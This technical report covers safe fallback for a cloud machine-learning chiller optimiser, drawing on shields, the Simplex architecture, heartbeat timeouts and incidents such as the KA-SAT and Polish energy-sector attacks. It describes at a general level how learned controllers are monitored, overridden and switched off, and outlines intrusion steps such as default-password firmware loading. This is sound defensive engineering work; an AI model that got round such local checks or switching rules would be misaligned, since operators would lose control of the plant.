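Shared sensors are a similar weakness. If a supply-water sensor reads 2°F too low, the service's prediction and the local controller's check can both place the water within its limit, while the water reaching the building is warmer than either indicates. Comparing the sensor with a second one nearby would reveal the error. A check based on a different physical quantity, such as room temperature, is better still.

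Canadian regulation requires a nuclear power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated from them as possible, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Separation this complete would be excessive for an office chiller plant, but a site can apply the principle with little effort by having its operators write the local limits themselves, from equipment manuals and experience, instead of copying the service's configuration file.

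### Command priority in BACnet

Even a correct setpoint has to compete with other commands. A schedule, an operator, a fire-safety system and a remote service may all want to set the same value. BACnet settles this with 16 priority levels, of which 1 is the highest. Each commandable value has 16 slots, one per level, and the plant uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is not empty. NIST's guide to specifying BACnet systems lists the standard assignments:

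| Priority | Standard use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7, 9–16 | Available for the site to assign |

A command stays in its slot until a device writing at the same priority level replaces it or releases it by writing the special value NULL. Chipkin notes that if two devices share a level, the later command overwrites the earlier one. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that a write without a stated priority goes to level 16, and that the device uses a stored default when all slots are empty. The scheme can order commands from honest senders, but it does not protect against a hostile one because each sender chooses its own priority.

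The rule that a command stays in effect until someone releases it is dangerous for remote control. Suppose the remote service writes a chilled-water setpoint at priority 10 and the local sequence of operations writes at priority 15. If the service crashes without releasing its slot, its last setpoint continues to override the local one, because the lower number takes precedence.

| Time | Event | Slot 8 (operator) | Slot 10 (service) | Slot 15 (sequence) | Setpoint in use |
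|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | The sequence is in charge | Empty | Empty | 46°F | 46°F |
| 14:00 | The service writes 50°F | Empty | 50°F | 46°F | 50°F |
| 14:03 | The service crashes | Empty | 50°F | 46°F | 50°F |
| 15:00 | The load rises and the sequence writes 43°F | Empty | 50°F | 43°F | 50°F |
| 15:20 | An operator overrides with 43°F | 43°F | 50°F | 43°F | 43°F |
| 16:00 | The operator releases the override | Empty | 50°F | 43°F | 50°F |
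| 16:10 | A technician writes NULL at priority 10 | Empty | Empty | 43°F | 43°F |

From 15:00 the sequence calculates the right setpoint, but the plant does not use it. The operator's override helps only while it lasts, because the old command is still stored and takes effect again when the override ends. Every value in the table is within the permitted range, and 50°F may have been a good choice at 14:00, so checking each value when it was written would have found nothing wrong.

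Stuck commands are a familiar fault in building controls. Schneider Electric's support note *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) covers cases where a customer's schedule or program cannot change a value because another process has set it at a higher priority. The remedy is to release the higher-priority command by hand. The note does not cover how often this happens or whether remote services commonly cause it.

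One way to avoid the problem is to give the fallback the higher priority. The sequence would write at level 10 and release that slot only while the service is in charge, and the service would write at level 15. If the service stops, the sequence writes at level 10 again, which immediately overrides any value the service left at level 15. The sequence still needs a way to detect that the service has stopped.

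Alternatively, the service can write to a separate "requested" value, and a program on site runs the checks and copies the result to the plant's real setpoint. Some chillers work similarly. According to ManualsLib's *Priority assignment*, a page from a Carrier chiller manual, the machine copies the highest-priority network command to the value it uses only when its operating type is set to "Network". Otherwise, its own controller determines the value and ignores the network priorities. A service connected to such a chiller should read back the value in use, because the object it wrote to will show the service's request even when the chiller is ignoring it.

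NIST also advises designers to specify the default for every such value. This is easy to overlook because the default has no effect until all the slots are empty. If the service releases its command and the sequence has stopped writing, the plant will run on the default until someone intervenes.

### Harmless commands in a harmful order

A series of commands could pass all the checks so far and still leave the plant unable to handle a rise in load. For example, on a mild morning the service might stop one of two running chillers, which is reasonable because the load is low. Over the next half hour it raises the water temperature and reduces the flow in small steps, each within the permitted range and the rate limit. Then the sun comes out and the load doubles. The stopped chiller still has more than an hour of its required rest time left, so even a perfect fallback cannot restart it without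 breaking the rule that protects it.

The range check failed here because it tested each current value but not which states the plant could still reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate this for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, while 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

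A simple range check would allow the controller to open the valve at 95 litres, since the tank is not full. But the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres may flow in with nothing flowing out, bringing the level to 101 litres. The highest safe level for opening the valve is 93 litres, because adding 6 brings it to 99. By the same reasoning, the valve has to open before the tank is nearly empty, and in the example it stays open until the level reaches 4 litres.

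The program that enforces these rules is called a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it in advance by treating control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment responds in the worst way the plant model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid breaking the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state. Even the small tank produces a game with 602 states, so a chiller plant with twelve setpoints would need a much simplified model.

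A shield can give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the controller's choice and replace any unsafe action. The second arrangement suits a remote service because the service needs no information about the shield. The service can also send a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe entry. BCOOLER already scores many candidates, so it could send its best ten, and the site could reject one without losing the whole cycle.

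The guarantee holds however the learned controller works, so a retrained model needs no new proof. But the plant model has to include everything the real plant can do. If the real inlet can deliver 3 litres per second and the model excludes that rate, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 93 litres and the tank can overflow. Formally, once the plant does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer applies.

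### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, applies a similar idea to whole controllers. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the plant in normal conditions, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) gives the rule of rejecting any command that might lead to instability and giving the rest the benefit of the doubt. The decision module only has to determine whether the simple controller could still recover after a command, not whether the command is optimal.

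Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definition that makes this precise. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable, such as a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall. The decision module therefore has to switch before the plant leaves the recoverable set. A common method is to keep a margin of

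$$m = v_{\max}\,\Delta t$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change and $\Delta t$ is the time between checks.

Suppose a building's chilled water must stay below 50°F. Another chiller needs several minutes to start, so the fallback must take over by 48°F. If the water can warm by at most 0.3°F per minute and the site checks every five minutes, the water could warm by 1.5°F between checks, so the site has to switch at 46.5°F. With a check every minute, it could wait until 47.7°F. More frequent local checks therefore give the remote service more freedom to save energy. The 48°F limit depends on the state of the plant. It is lower if the spare chiller is still in its rest period, which the range check did not account for on the mild morning.

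Sha lists three conditions for the guarantee. Faults in the complex controller must not corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must run on time and work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the simple controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the complex controller and the operating system crashes, the protection is lost. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip. A cloud service already has the advantage of separation, because its software runs on different hardware from the local controller.

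Physical faults are a further difficulty. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant's behaviour so much that the original design no longer works. A chiller fouled with scale or a jammed valve reduces the range of conditions from which the fallback can recover, so a switching limit calculated for a plant without faults will be too loose.

Designers disagree about how much to require of the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. The backup can be very simple. One aircraft system avoids hitting the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up. It is usually harder to determine the states from which the backup can recover the system.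 *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this as the main constraint on safe switching, and compares methods that calculate the boundary of these states in advance with methods that test commands while the system is running.

Like a Simplex system, the plants in the Trane trials had a learned controller, local checks and a rule-based fallback, but they lacked its guarantee. The team could not calculate the recoverable states because it had no accurate simulator. The sequence of operations also broke some of the measured limits. This does not make the sequence unsafe, since some of those limits were too tight, but it is not a verified controller in Sha's sense. The main evidence for it is years of ordinary use, which is reasonable evidence for conditions in which it has run before but weaker evidence for the states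 in which a remote service might hand over the plant.

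## Detecting a lost connection and handing control back

The local checks run only when a message arrives, so they can't detect a lost connection. The plant keeps running on its last setpoints until something on site detects that messages have stopped. The site then needs a replacement for those setpoints and, later, a way to decide when the cloud service may resume control.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

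The service sends a heartbeat at a fixed interval, whether or not it has a new setpoint. Each heartbeat resets a timer in the local controller. If the timer reaches the timeout, the controller treats the service as lost.

Timeouts vary with the speed of the equipment. Under ESAcademy's test script for CANopen, a network for machines and vehicles, a device should report the loss 750 to 1,000 milliseconds after the last heartbeat. For commands that limit the output of generators such as solar systems, EEBus Initiative's *EEBus High-Level Test Specification Limitation of Power Production* (2024) requires a heartbeat at least every 60 seconds and sets the timeout at 120 seconds. A building-control manual, ManualsLib's *LTE Mode / S-Mode*, specifies a heartbeat every 15 minutes and a timeout of 31 minutes. The last two timeouts cover about two intervals, so one lost heartbeat does not trigger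 them. The extra minute in the manual also allows for a heartbeat that arrives slightly late.

A short timeout catches a real failure early but also reacts to brief network faults. Suppose the service sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1 percent of them at random:

| Missed heartbeats that trigger the timeout | Longest time to detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | About 14 a day |
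| 2 | About 2 minutes | About 1 a week |
| 3 | About 3 minutes | About 1 in two years |

Real networks tend to lose heartbeats in bursts, so the last row is too optimistic. A router that takes four minutes to restart would trigger all three timeouts.

A false alarm wastes little energy in a cooling plant. At the university in the Trane trials, rule-based control used about 10 percent more energy than BCOOLER, so a plant that draws 300 kW would use about 30 kWh extra during an unnecessary hour on the sequence of operations. Wear can matter more if the two controllers call for different numbers of chillers, because repeated handovers would keep starting and stopping them. A service with a five-minute cycle could reasonably use a timeout of 11 minutes, which tolerates one missed message but not two.

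It is better to send a heartbeat only after the optimiser completes a cycle. If a separate communication program sends it, heartbeats can continue after the optimiser has crashed and the setpoints have gone out of date. The connection can also fail in one direction, so that heartbeats reach the site but measurements no longer reach the service. EEBus requires both sides to send heartbeats, which lets each side detect a failure of its incoming path. The service can also include in its heartbeats the sequence number of the last measurement it received, so that the site can check whether its messages are getting through.

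The timer has to run on site, and someone has to configure it. Lenze (2011), a manual for a motor drive, shows two ways this can go wrong. The drive's default response to a missed heartbeat is "No response", so unless a technician changes the setting, the drive reports a fault but takes no protective action. Monitoring also starts only after the first heartbeat arrives. If the drive restarts during an outage, monitoring doesn't start and the drive never detects the loss. EEBus avoids this second problem by restricting a device's output after every restart, before any message arrives from the other side.

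### What the plant does during the silence

The simplest response to a lost connection is to hold the last setpoint, which BACnet devices do by default. Holding works well for one or two missed cycles, since weather and load usually change little in ten minutes. After several hours, the building may still be using a water temperature suited to the previous night's conditions.

One way to limit this is to give each command an expiry time. An EEBus limit can carry a duration, and the device deactivates the limit when the duration runs out, without needing a release message. A chilled-water setpoint could work the same way, expiring after 15 minutes unless a new message extends it.

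The service can also send a plan in advance, such as the next 12 setpoints, for the site to follow during an outage. This is better than holding the last setpoint if the load changes as expected, as when an office fills up at nine o'clock. But the service has to forecast the load and the weather to make the plan. BCOOLER would have needed changes to supply one, because it chose a single action at a time and its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

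Moving to a fixed safe value needs no forecast. For a chilled-water plant, this might mean water at 42°F with every tower available, which wastes energy but can carry a high load. The value has to suit the equipment. The OPC Foundation's safety protocol sets the safety data to zero after a timeout, and an engineer who wants any other value has to program it. Zero is a sensible speed for a conveyor belt, but it would close a cooling valve. With EEBus, the danger is to the electricity grid, so the device restricts its output to a preset limit. It stays there for a minimum of 2 to 24 hours, unless the connection returns with a valid command. evcc, a home energy manager that supports EEBus, uses two hours by default.

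A safe value also has to take effect when control fails. According to The Stack (2026), the cooling at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo should have gone to maximum when its control system failed in 2019, but it shut down instead.

The last option is to return to the sequence of operations, as the Trane sites did. The sequence uses current measurements, so unlike a held setpoint or a fixed value, it can respond to a rising load. However, it needs more components to be working than the other options do, including sensors, the BMS and the program itself.

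A site might use these responses in turn, holding the last setpoints until the timeout, then running the sequence, and using fixed safe values only if the BMS has failed as well. Switching to the sequence can change a setpoint abruptly. If the service last set the water temperature to 52°F and the sequence sets it to 44°F, the setpoint drops by 8 degrees at once. The load on the chillers then rises sharply, and the sequence may start another chiller that would not have been needed if the change had been more gradual.

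### Blending a stored plan with local control

Skarin, Eker and colleagues (2019), in *An assisting Model Predictive Controller approach to Control over the Cloud*, propose a gradual change instead. The controller in the cloud uses model predictive control: it has a model of the process and searches for the sequence of control signals with the lowest predicted cost,

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(x_i^{T} Q x_i + u_i^{T} R u_i\right) + x_N^{T} P x_N$$

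Here $x_i$ is the predicted state, measured as a distance from the target, $u_i$ is the control signal, and $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, $R$ the penalty for heavy actuator use, and $P$ the penalty for any error remaining at the end of the plan. The state and the control signals must also stay within limits.

The local controller minimises the same kind of cost function, but over an infinite horizon and without the limits. The exact solution is $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed table of numbers, so a small device can compute it almost instantly. Because the formula ignores the limits, the local controller may drive the process past one.

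The two work together as follows:

1. At every step, the local controller sends the state of the process to the cloud and asks for plans of several lengths.
2. The cloud computes these plans in parallel. Each has to end in a state from which the local controller can carry on without breaking a limit.
3. The local controller takes the shortest plan that arrives in time, carries out its first signal and stores the rest.
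4. If no plan arrives, the local controller computes its own signal and blends it with the next one in the stored plan.
5. As the silence continues, the weight of the local signal rises until the local controller is fully in charge.
6. When a new plan arrives, the local controller stops blending and uses it.

The blend in steps 4 and 5 is

$$u_k = \beta_k\, u_k^{\text{local}} + (1-\beta_k)\, u_k^{\text{remote}}$$

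where $\beta_k$ starts near 0 and rises to 1. The requirement in step 2 resembles the recoverable states of the Simplex architecture, but it applies only to the end of the plan, and the connection may fail in the middle.

Skarin and colleagues used a simulated process with two state variables to show why neither switching to the local controller at once nor following the stored plan to the end is enough. The cloud's plan ran along the edge of the permitted region. When they cut the connection after a few steps and the local controller took over immediately, the process went far outside that region. In another run, they followed all ten stored signals before switching. One number in the model was wrong by about 2.7 percent, and because nothing corrected the error along the way, the process moved away from its intended path. During the first steps, the blend still draws on the stored plan,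 which accounts for the limits, while the local controller increasingly corrects for what actually happens.

A second simulation modeled a ball rolling on a tilting beam, with 20 control steps per second. The local controller alone let the ball run off the end unless the team limited how far it could move the ball at once, which made it slower. During a connection loss of 1.8 seconds, or 36 steps, the controller shifted gradually to purely local control and stayed there until the connection returned. The simulation had no noise or disturbances, so it was an easy test of the method.

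The same simulation tested a slow network, where more than 76 percent of delays exceeded the 50-millisecond deadline. The controller often kept following a stored plan for the previous target after the target had changed, and it used a fresh plan from the cloud in only 75.6 percent of the steps. Adding a second server close to the process raised that share to 96.5 percent.

Suppose a chiller plant's stored remote setpoint is 52°F and its local setpoint is 44°F. As $\beta$ rises through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the plant receives setpoints of 50, 48, 46 and 44°F. If the first step happens when the timeout expires and the rest follow at five-minute intervals, the plant receives the local setpoint 15 minutes after the timeout. This is only an analogy, because Skarin and colleagues blend signals such as a motor voltage, in a process hundreds of times faster than a cooling plant.

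Some of the twelve Trane setpoints could not be blended. For example, a site can't run one and a half chillers, so it would need a separate rule for switching machines. Blending also delays the local controller. If the load has jumped and the water is near its upper temperature limit, the site should go straight to 44°F, even though the change is sharper.

Skarin and colleagues state that the blend does not guarantee that the process stays within its limits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud-Assisted Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Finite-Duration Tasks*, take up this problem. In their scheme the site requests one plan at the start of a task, such as a lane change by a car, and then needs no connection. They calculate how far the real state can drift from the plan:

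$$\lVert \hat{x}_k - x_k \rVert \le g^k \epsilon_0 + \omega\,(1 + g + \dots + g^{k-1})$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps, $x_k$ is the actual state, $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error, and $\omega$ is the largest disturbance in one step. An existing error can grow by at most a factor of $g$ per step.

Take a water temperature with $g = 1.1$, $\epsilon_0 = 0.2$°F and $\omega = 0.1$°F. The error could reach 0.6°F after three steps (15 minutes) and 2.8°F after twelve (an hour). To keep the water below 50°F, its planned temperature would have to stay below 49.4°F at 15 minutes and below 47.2°F at an hour. If $g$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink and the bound levels off, so the plan stays useful for longer. Either way, the guarantee depends on knowing the largest disturbance in advance, and a building's operators may have only a rough idea of it. Li and colleagues tested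 the scheme in simulation, with a rule that switches between the cloud's plan and a simpler local optimiser, choosing the one with the lower worst-case cost.

More recent research has extended cloud control to moving vehicles. Ali and colleagues' review of cloud-based control cites a 2025 method for keeping a line of vehicles stable despite network delay, and a 2026 method for steering an autonomous vehicle along a path using real-time optimisation in the cloud. It also lists certifying the local fallback as an open problem.

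### How long a plant can wait

When cooling falls short of the heat load, the difference warms whatever is available to absorb it, such as the water in a tank. The time until the temperature has risen too far is

$$t = \frac{C\,\Delta T}{P_{\text{load}} - P_{\text{cooling}}}$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity of the store, $\Delta T$ is the allowed rise, and the denominator is the cooling shortfall.

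A tank with 50 m³ of water has a heat capacity of about 209 MJ per kelvin. If the water may warm by 6 K, it can absorb about 1,256 MJ. With a 1 MW load and no cooling, the tank lasts about 21 minutes. If the plant holds its last setpoints and its cooling falls 10 percent short of the load, the tank lasts about 3.5 hours.

A data hall without a tank has much less time. The table compares the tank with two hypothetical cases: the air in a 1,000 m³ hall with a 1 MW load, and a 120 kW liquid-cooled rack with 100 litres of water-based coolant. The air and the coolant are each allowed to warm by 10 K.

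| Heat store | Heat it can absorb | Time with no cooling | Time with a 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m³ water tank | 1,256 MJ | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Air in the hall | 12 MJ | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Coolant in the rack | 4.2 MJ | 35 seconds | 6 minutes |

The figure for air is a lower bound, because the servers, floor and walls also absorb heat. SDCC, a computing centre at the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported that servers began shutting down automatically about half an hour after its chilled water failed. The figure for the rack could be too high, because some systems hold little liquid in reserve. Amazon describes one designed to use just enough to keep its servers from overheating. If the coolant pump stops, the liquid in the pipes hardly helps, since it no longer carries heat away from the chips.

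If the remote service is lost, the chillers continue to run at their last setpoints, and there may be no cooling shortfall at first. A shortfall develops as the load rises or the weather warms, so the right-hand column is usually the relevant one. It appears sooner if the service's last commands left little spare capacity, as in the mild-morning example.

The available time has to cover detection, the change of control and the equipment's response. With an 11-minute timeout and a chiller that takes ten minutes to start, the plant needs 21 minutes. That is well within the time available during a 10 percent shortfall on the tank, but a complete loss of cooling leaves no margin. In that case, a temperature alarm should start the response long before the heartbeat timer does.

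Minimum rest times can also use up the margin. Under the Trane rule, a chiller that the service stopped just before the connection failed may have to stay off for up to two hours. The tank can cover a 10 percent shortfall for that long, but it can cover a 20 percent shortfall for only 105 minutes, so the water would become too warm before a two-hour rest ended. A site can prevent this by letting the service stop a chiller only if the stored cooling would last through the rest period.

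The calculation also gives a limit on how long a site can hold its setpoints while waiting for the service to return. An AWS cloud disruption in October 2025 lasted about 14.5 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Even with the tank and a shortfall of only 10 percent, held setpoints would have failed after the first quarter of that disruption.

### When the service may return

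Skarin and colleagues return control to the cloud as soon as one plan arrives in time. Hegazy and Hefeeda use a similar rule in *Industrial Automation as a Cloud Service* (2015), where cloud controllers drive pumps and valves directly and the main controller takes over from its backup as soon as it recovers. This rule suits a process that settles in seconds, but in a chiller plant the effects of a handover last much longer. Luo and colleagues dropped two hours of data after each handover for this reason, so a connection that fails every hour could leave the plant in transition all day.

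A faulty router might alternate between 15 minutes of connection and 15 minutes of silence. With an 11-minute timeout and immediate return to cloud control, the plant would change controllers 96 times a day. The two-hour rule for chillers would block most of the starts and stops, but the water temperature would still swing back and forth. If the site requires 30 minutes of unbroken heartbeats before it readmits the service, the plant changes controllers only once and stays on its fallback until someone repairs the router. The site can also double the required time after each failure, up to a few hours, so that a service that fails once a month returns quickly and an unreliable one waits longer.

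A heartbeat alone is a weak reason to return control, because it contains no decision about the plant's present state. After an outage, EEBus also requires a new command, and the device considers the limit in that command only if it arrives within 60 seconds of a heartbeat. If the device accepts an active limit, it leaves the failsafe state and applies the limit. If heartbeats return but no command follows within 120 seconds, the device may start to run independently.

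The service should base its new command on measurements made after the connection returned. During the outage, the sequence may have started a chiller, changed the water flow and begun a rest period on another machine, and the service would have received no data about these changes. The site can therefore first send a full set of measurements, the setpoints in use and the remaining rest times, then request a command based on them.

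Old commands may still be in transit. Hegazy and Hefeeda describe how the internet's usual transport protocol can hold back delayed messages and then deliver several at once. The plant's interface writes them one after another, so the last one overrides the rest. This is harmless for a valve position, which a newer message immediately replaces. A delayed command to stop a chiller is more dangerous because it takes effect on arrival and may be impossible to reverse for two hours. During fallback, the site should discard any command that the service computed before the connection returned.

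The change back can also cause a jump, because two controllers that started at different times will have built up different integral terms. Hegazy and Hefeeda have the waiting controller continually set its integral to

$$I_0 = u_{\text{last}} - P - D$$

where $u_{\text{last}}$ is the last command that the equipment carried out, and $P$ and $D$ are the controller's responses to the present error and to its rate of change. If a pump is running at 60 percent and the waiting controller's other terms add up to 10, its integral starts at 50 and its first command is also 60 percent. Without this correction, both changes of control in their experiment produced a visible bump in the flow. In a plant that receives only setpoints, the local loops never stop, so the correction is mainly useful for any program in the sequence that adjusts a setpoint gradually.

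The Trane sites had stricter rules for letting BCOOLER resume control. The plant left BCOOLER's control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Staff at Trane or on the development team could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to switch it back on before it could resume. Some savings are lost this way if nobody is available at night, but a person has the chance to find out what went wrong. A sensible compromise is to let the service resume automatically after a lost connection but require a person's approval after a constraint violation, because restoring the connection does not correct a bad model.

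### Failures with a common cause

Some events disable the remote service and raise the need for cooling at the same time. The clearest case is a service hosted in the data centre whose cooling it controls. If the cooling fails, the hall warms up, the servers shut down, and the service goes offline when it is most needed. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reported that a cooling failure in Virginia took AWS services offline, so this is a realistic risk for a cloud company. Hosting the service in another region avoids this problem. The fallback may face the same risk, since many building management systems run on ordinary servers that may be in the hall they help to cool.

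A failure in one cloud region can also disable the tools for dealing with it. AWS (2021) explained after an earlier outage that its monitoring, its authorisation services and part of its system for managing virtual machines shared an internal network. An operator who relies on the same cloud for the control service, the alarms and the login page may lose all three at once. A device on site should therefore alert staff when the connection is lost, preferably by a different route, such as the mobile phone network.

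Power cuts are another shared cause, because a short cut can stop the chillers and restart the router, the gateway and the local controllers. When power returns, the controllers may be ready before the connection is. A controller that monitors heartbeats only after receiving the first one, like the Lenze drive, would then wait indefinitely. Staff may also be unable to step in. DatacenterDynamics reported that a fire-suppression system activated at an AWS site in Frankfurt and kept operators from restoring the cooling in time.

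A second internet connection helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each link is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, two independent links would both be down for about 53 minutes a year. If one tenth of the failures affect both links, for instance because the cables share a duct, that rises to about 9.5 hours.

*Implementation of Dual Internet Links for Industrial IoT* also uses two providers to detect anything an attacker has inserted, by comparing the data from both links within a time limit. A site that acts only on matching copies loses remote control when either link fails. Accepting a single copy keeps remote control working, but without the comparison.

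Hegazy and Hefeeda make the controllers redundant as well as the links. The plant's interface stores the last action and counts the time since each controller last acted. The main controller always acts, while the first backup acts only when the main controller's count exceeds a threshold, and a second backup waits longer. Because the counters run in one place and measure elapsed time, the controllers do not need synchronised clocks.

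Researchers tested a lost connection on a physical model of a solar power plant in Vancouver, with one controller in Singapore and another in São Paulo. Each controller worked in steps of 200 milliseconds. The researchers disconnected the main controller after 22 seconds and reconnected it after 78. The flow followed almost the same path as in a run without a failure.

The experiment covers the loss of one controller or its link. Both controllers ran on Amazon's cloud with the same software, so a faulty update or a locked account could have disabled both. Hegazy and Hefeeda recommend using different data centres or cloud providers, and different internet providers. Their design keeps emergency shutdown at the plant, where it does not depend on the cloud or an internet connection.

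## Sites that lost or cut their remote connection

Most public accounts of lost connections come from wind farms, heating plants and household devices. People or simple programs supervised this equipment remotely, and no machine-learning service is known to have chosen the setpoints. The cases are good evidence of how connections fail, what keeps running on site and how long repairs take, but not of how a plant performs on the setpoints that remain when a machine-learning controller loses its connection.

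| Case | What failed | What kept running | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT attack, 2022: 5,800 wind turbines | Remote monitoring and resets | Power generation | Eight weeks until over 95% were back | New modems or mobile links |
| Polish attack, 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | Contact with the grid operator and remote control | Power generation | Not published | Not published |
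| Polish attack, 2025: smaller heat and power plant | Local controllers, a steam turbine and water treatment | Heat and electricity supply to customers | Short, exact time not published | Factory reset, then backups of the control logic |
| Amazon outage, 2025: building and home devices | Apps, logins and new connections | Mostly local or manual control | About 4 to 7.5 hours | Cloud services came back |
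| Amazon outage, 2025: heated and cooled beds | Control of temperature and position | Some beds stayed at full heat | Not published | The maker added a local control mode |

### Wind turbines without their satellite link

On 24 February 2022, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the US company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. From there, the attacker sent many modems at once legitimate management commands that overwrote data in their memory, so the modems could no longer join the network.

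The German manufacturer Enercon used this network to monitor and service its turbines. About 5,800 of them, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, lost the connection. They kept generating in automatic mode, according to an Enercon statement republished by Evwind. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output, evidently by another route. But Enercon could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault, so it had to send a technician. It also received no monitoring data and asked owners to report faults.

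The damage from such a loss grows with time. If each of the 5,800 turbines needed a remote reset once every 100 days on average, 58 would stop every day, and the number idle would rise unless technicians could make 58 visits a day. A chiller plant that relies on a remote team to notice and clear faults has the same weakness, even if its fallback works perfectly.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but reconnecting the turbines took weeks. By 22 March, Enercon had 677 wind farms back online and 618 still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports 1,217 farms back online by 19 April. A factory reset could repair a modem, but where a remote update was not enough, Viasat found it quicker to send a replacement, and it shipped nearly 30,000.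 Enercon moved some farms to mobile networks. Many farms had no backup link, and the company began preparing one to sell to their owners.

Eight weeks is far longer than the outages that designers of cloud control usually have in mind. Even so, a cooling plant with a working fallback would use only modestly more energy. If the 300 kW plant in the earlier example used 10 percent more under its sequence of operations, the extra would be about 39 MWh over 54 days. The greater risk is that the sequence has to handle changes in season, load and equipment that nobody has tested it on for years.

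### Damaged controllers in Poland

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 also destroyed equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes what happened at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Each farm connects to the grid at a substation, which usually has no staff present. A remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation sends measurements to the grid operator and handles the operator's commands.

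The attackers entered through firewalls whose remote login was open to the internet and required only a password. At most of the farms, they then used a default account to load corrupted firmware onto the RTUs, which made the RTUs restart endlessly. On another make of RTU, they deleted the files. They also reset the devices that connect serial equipment to the network, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses, apparently to slow repairs.

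The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. This is weaker evidence for local control than the Enercon case, because CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation too. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the affected equipment. Interlocks do a similar job in a chiller plant, and one that shares a network and a default password with the remote link may fail along with it.

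The attack also shows the danger of putting too many functions in one gateway. At a cooling plant, the device that receives remote setpoints may also run the local checks, the heartbeat timer and the switch to the fallback. If an attacker wipes it, the plant loses all of these at once. A sequence of operations on a separate controller could continue, provided it can take over without a signal from the gateway.

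CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7:00, the attackers switched several of the plant's local Siemens controllers to stop mode and set a password that kept staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control logic, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

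The repair began at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the restored controllers again before then. Maintenance work was under way that day, and the plant's operator at first blamed a contractor's mistake. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, which made the attack harder to reconstruct.

A chiller plant would need the same backups, and a copy stored only in the vendor's cloud might be unreachable. If staff suspect an attack, they should cut the outside connections before reloading anything. They should also save the logs first if there is time, which there may not be at a plant with 21 minutes of stored cooling.

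### The Amazon outage and building controls

AWS traced its outage of 20 October 2025 to the software that maintains its DNS records, the directory that programs use to find one another. No attacker was involved. One copy of the software checked that its plan for the records was newer than the one in force, then ran into a long delay. Meanwhile, another copy installed a newer plan, which the first copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up program deleted the old plan, leaving an important record empty.

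A setpoint gateway could make the same mistake with a queued command, so it should check the command's age immediately before writing it.

AWS restored the DNS records after about two hours and 40 minutes, but recovery took most of the remaining 12 hours. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones. The program that manages the servers had to reconnect to so many of them that the attempts timed out before it could finish. Later, some health checks alternated between pass and fail, and automatic failover removed working equipment from service until engineers disabled the failover.

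An optimiser already running on its own server might therefore have kept running, while one that needed a new server or the affected database would have stopped. Customers' sites could also have slowed the recovery by reconnecting together. If 10,000 sites each contact a service every five minutes at evenly spread times, the service receives about 33 requests a second. If they all retry as soon as it returns, it receives 10,000 at once. Each site should therefore wait a random time before reconnecting.

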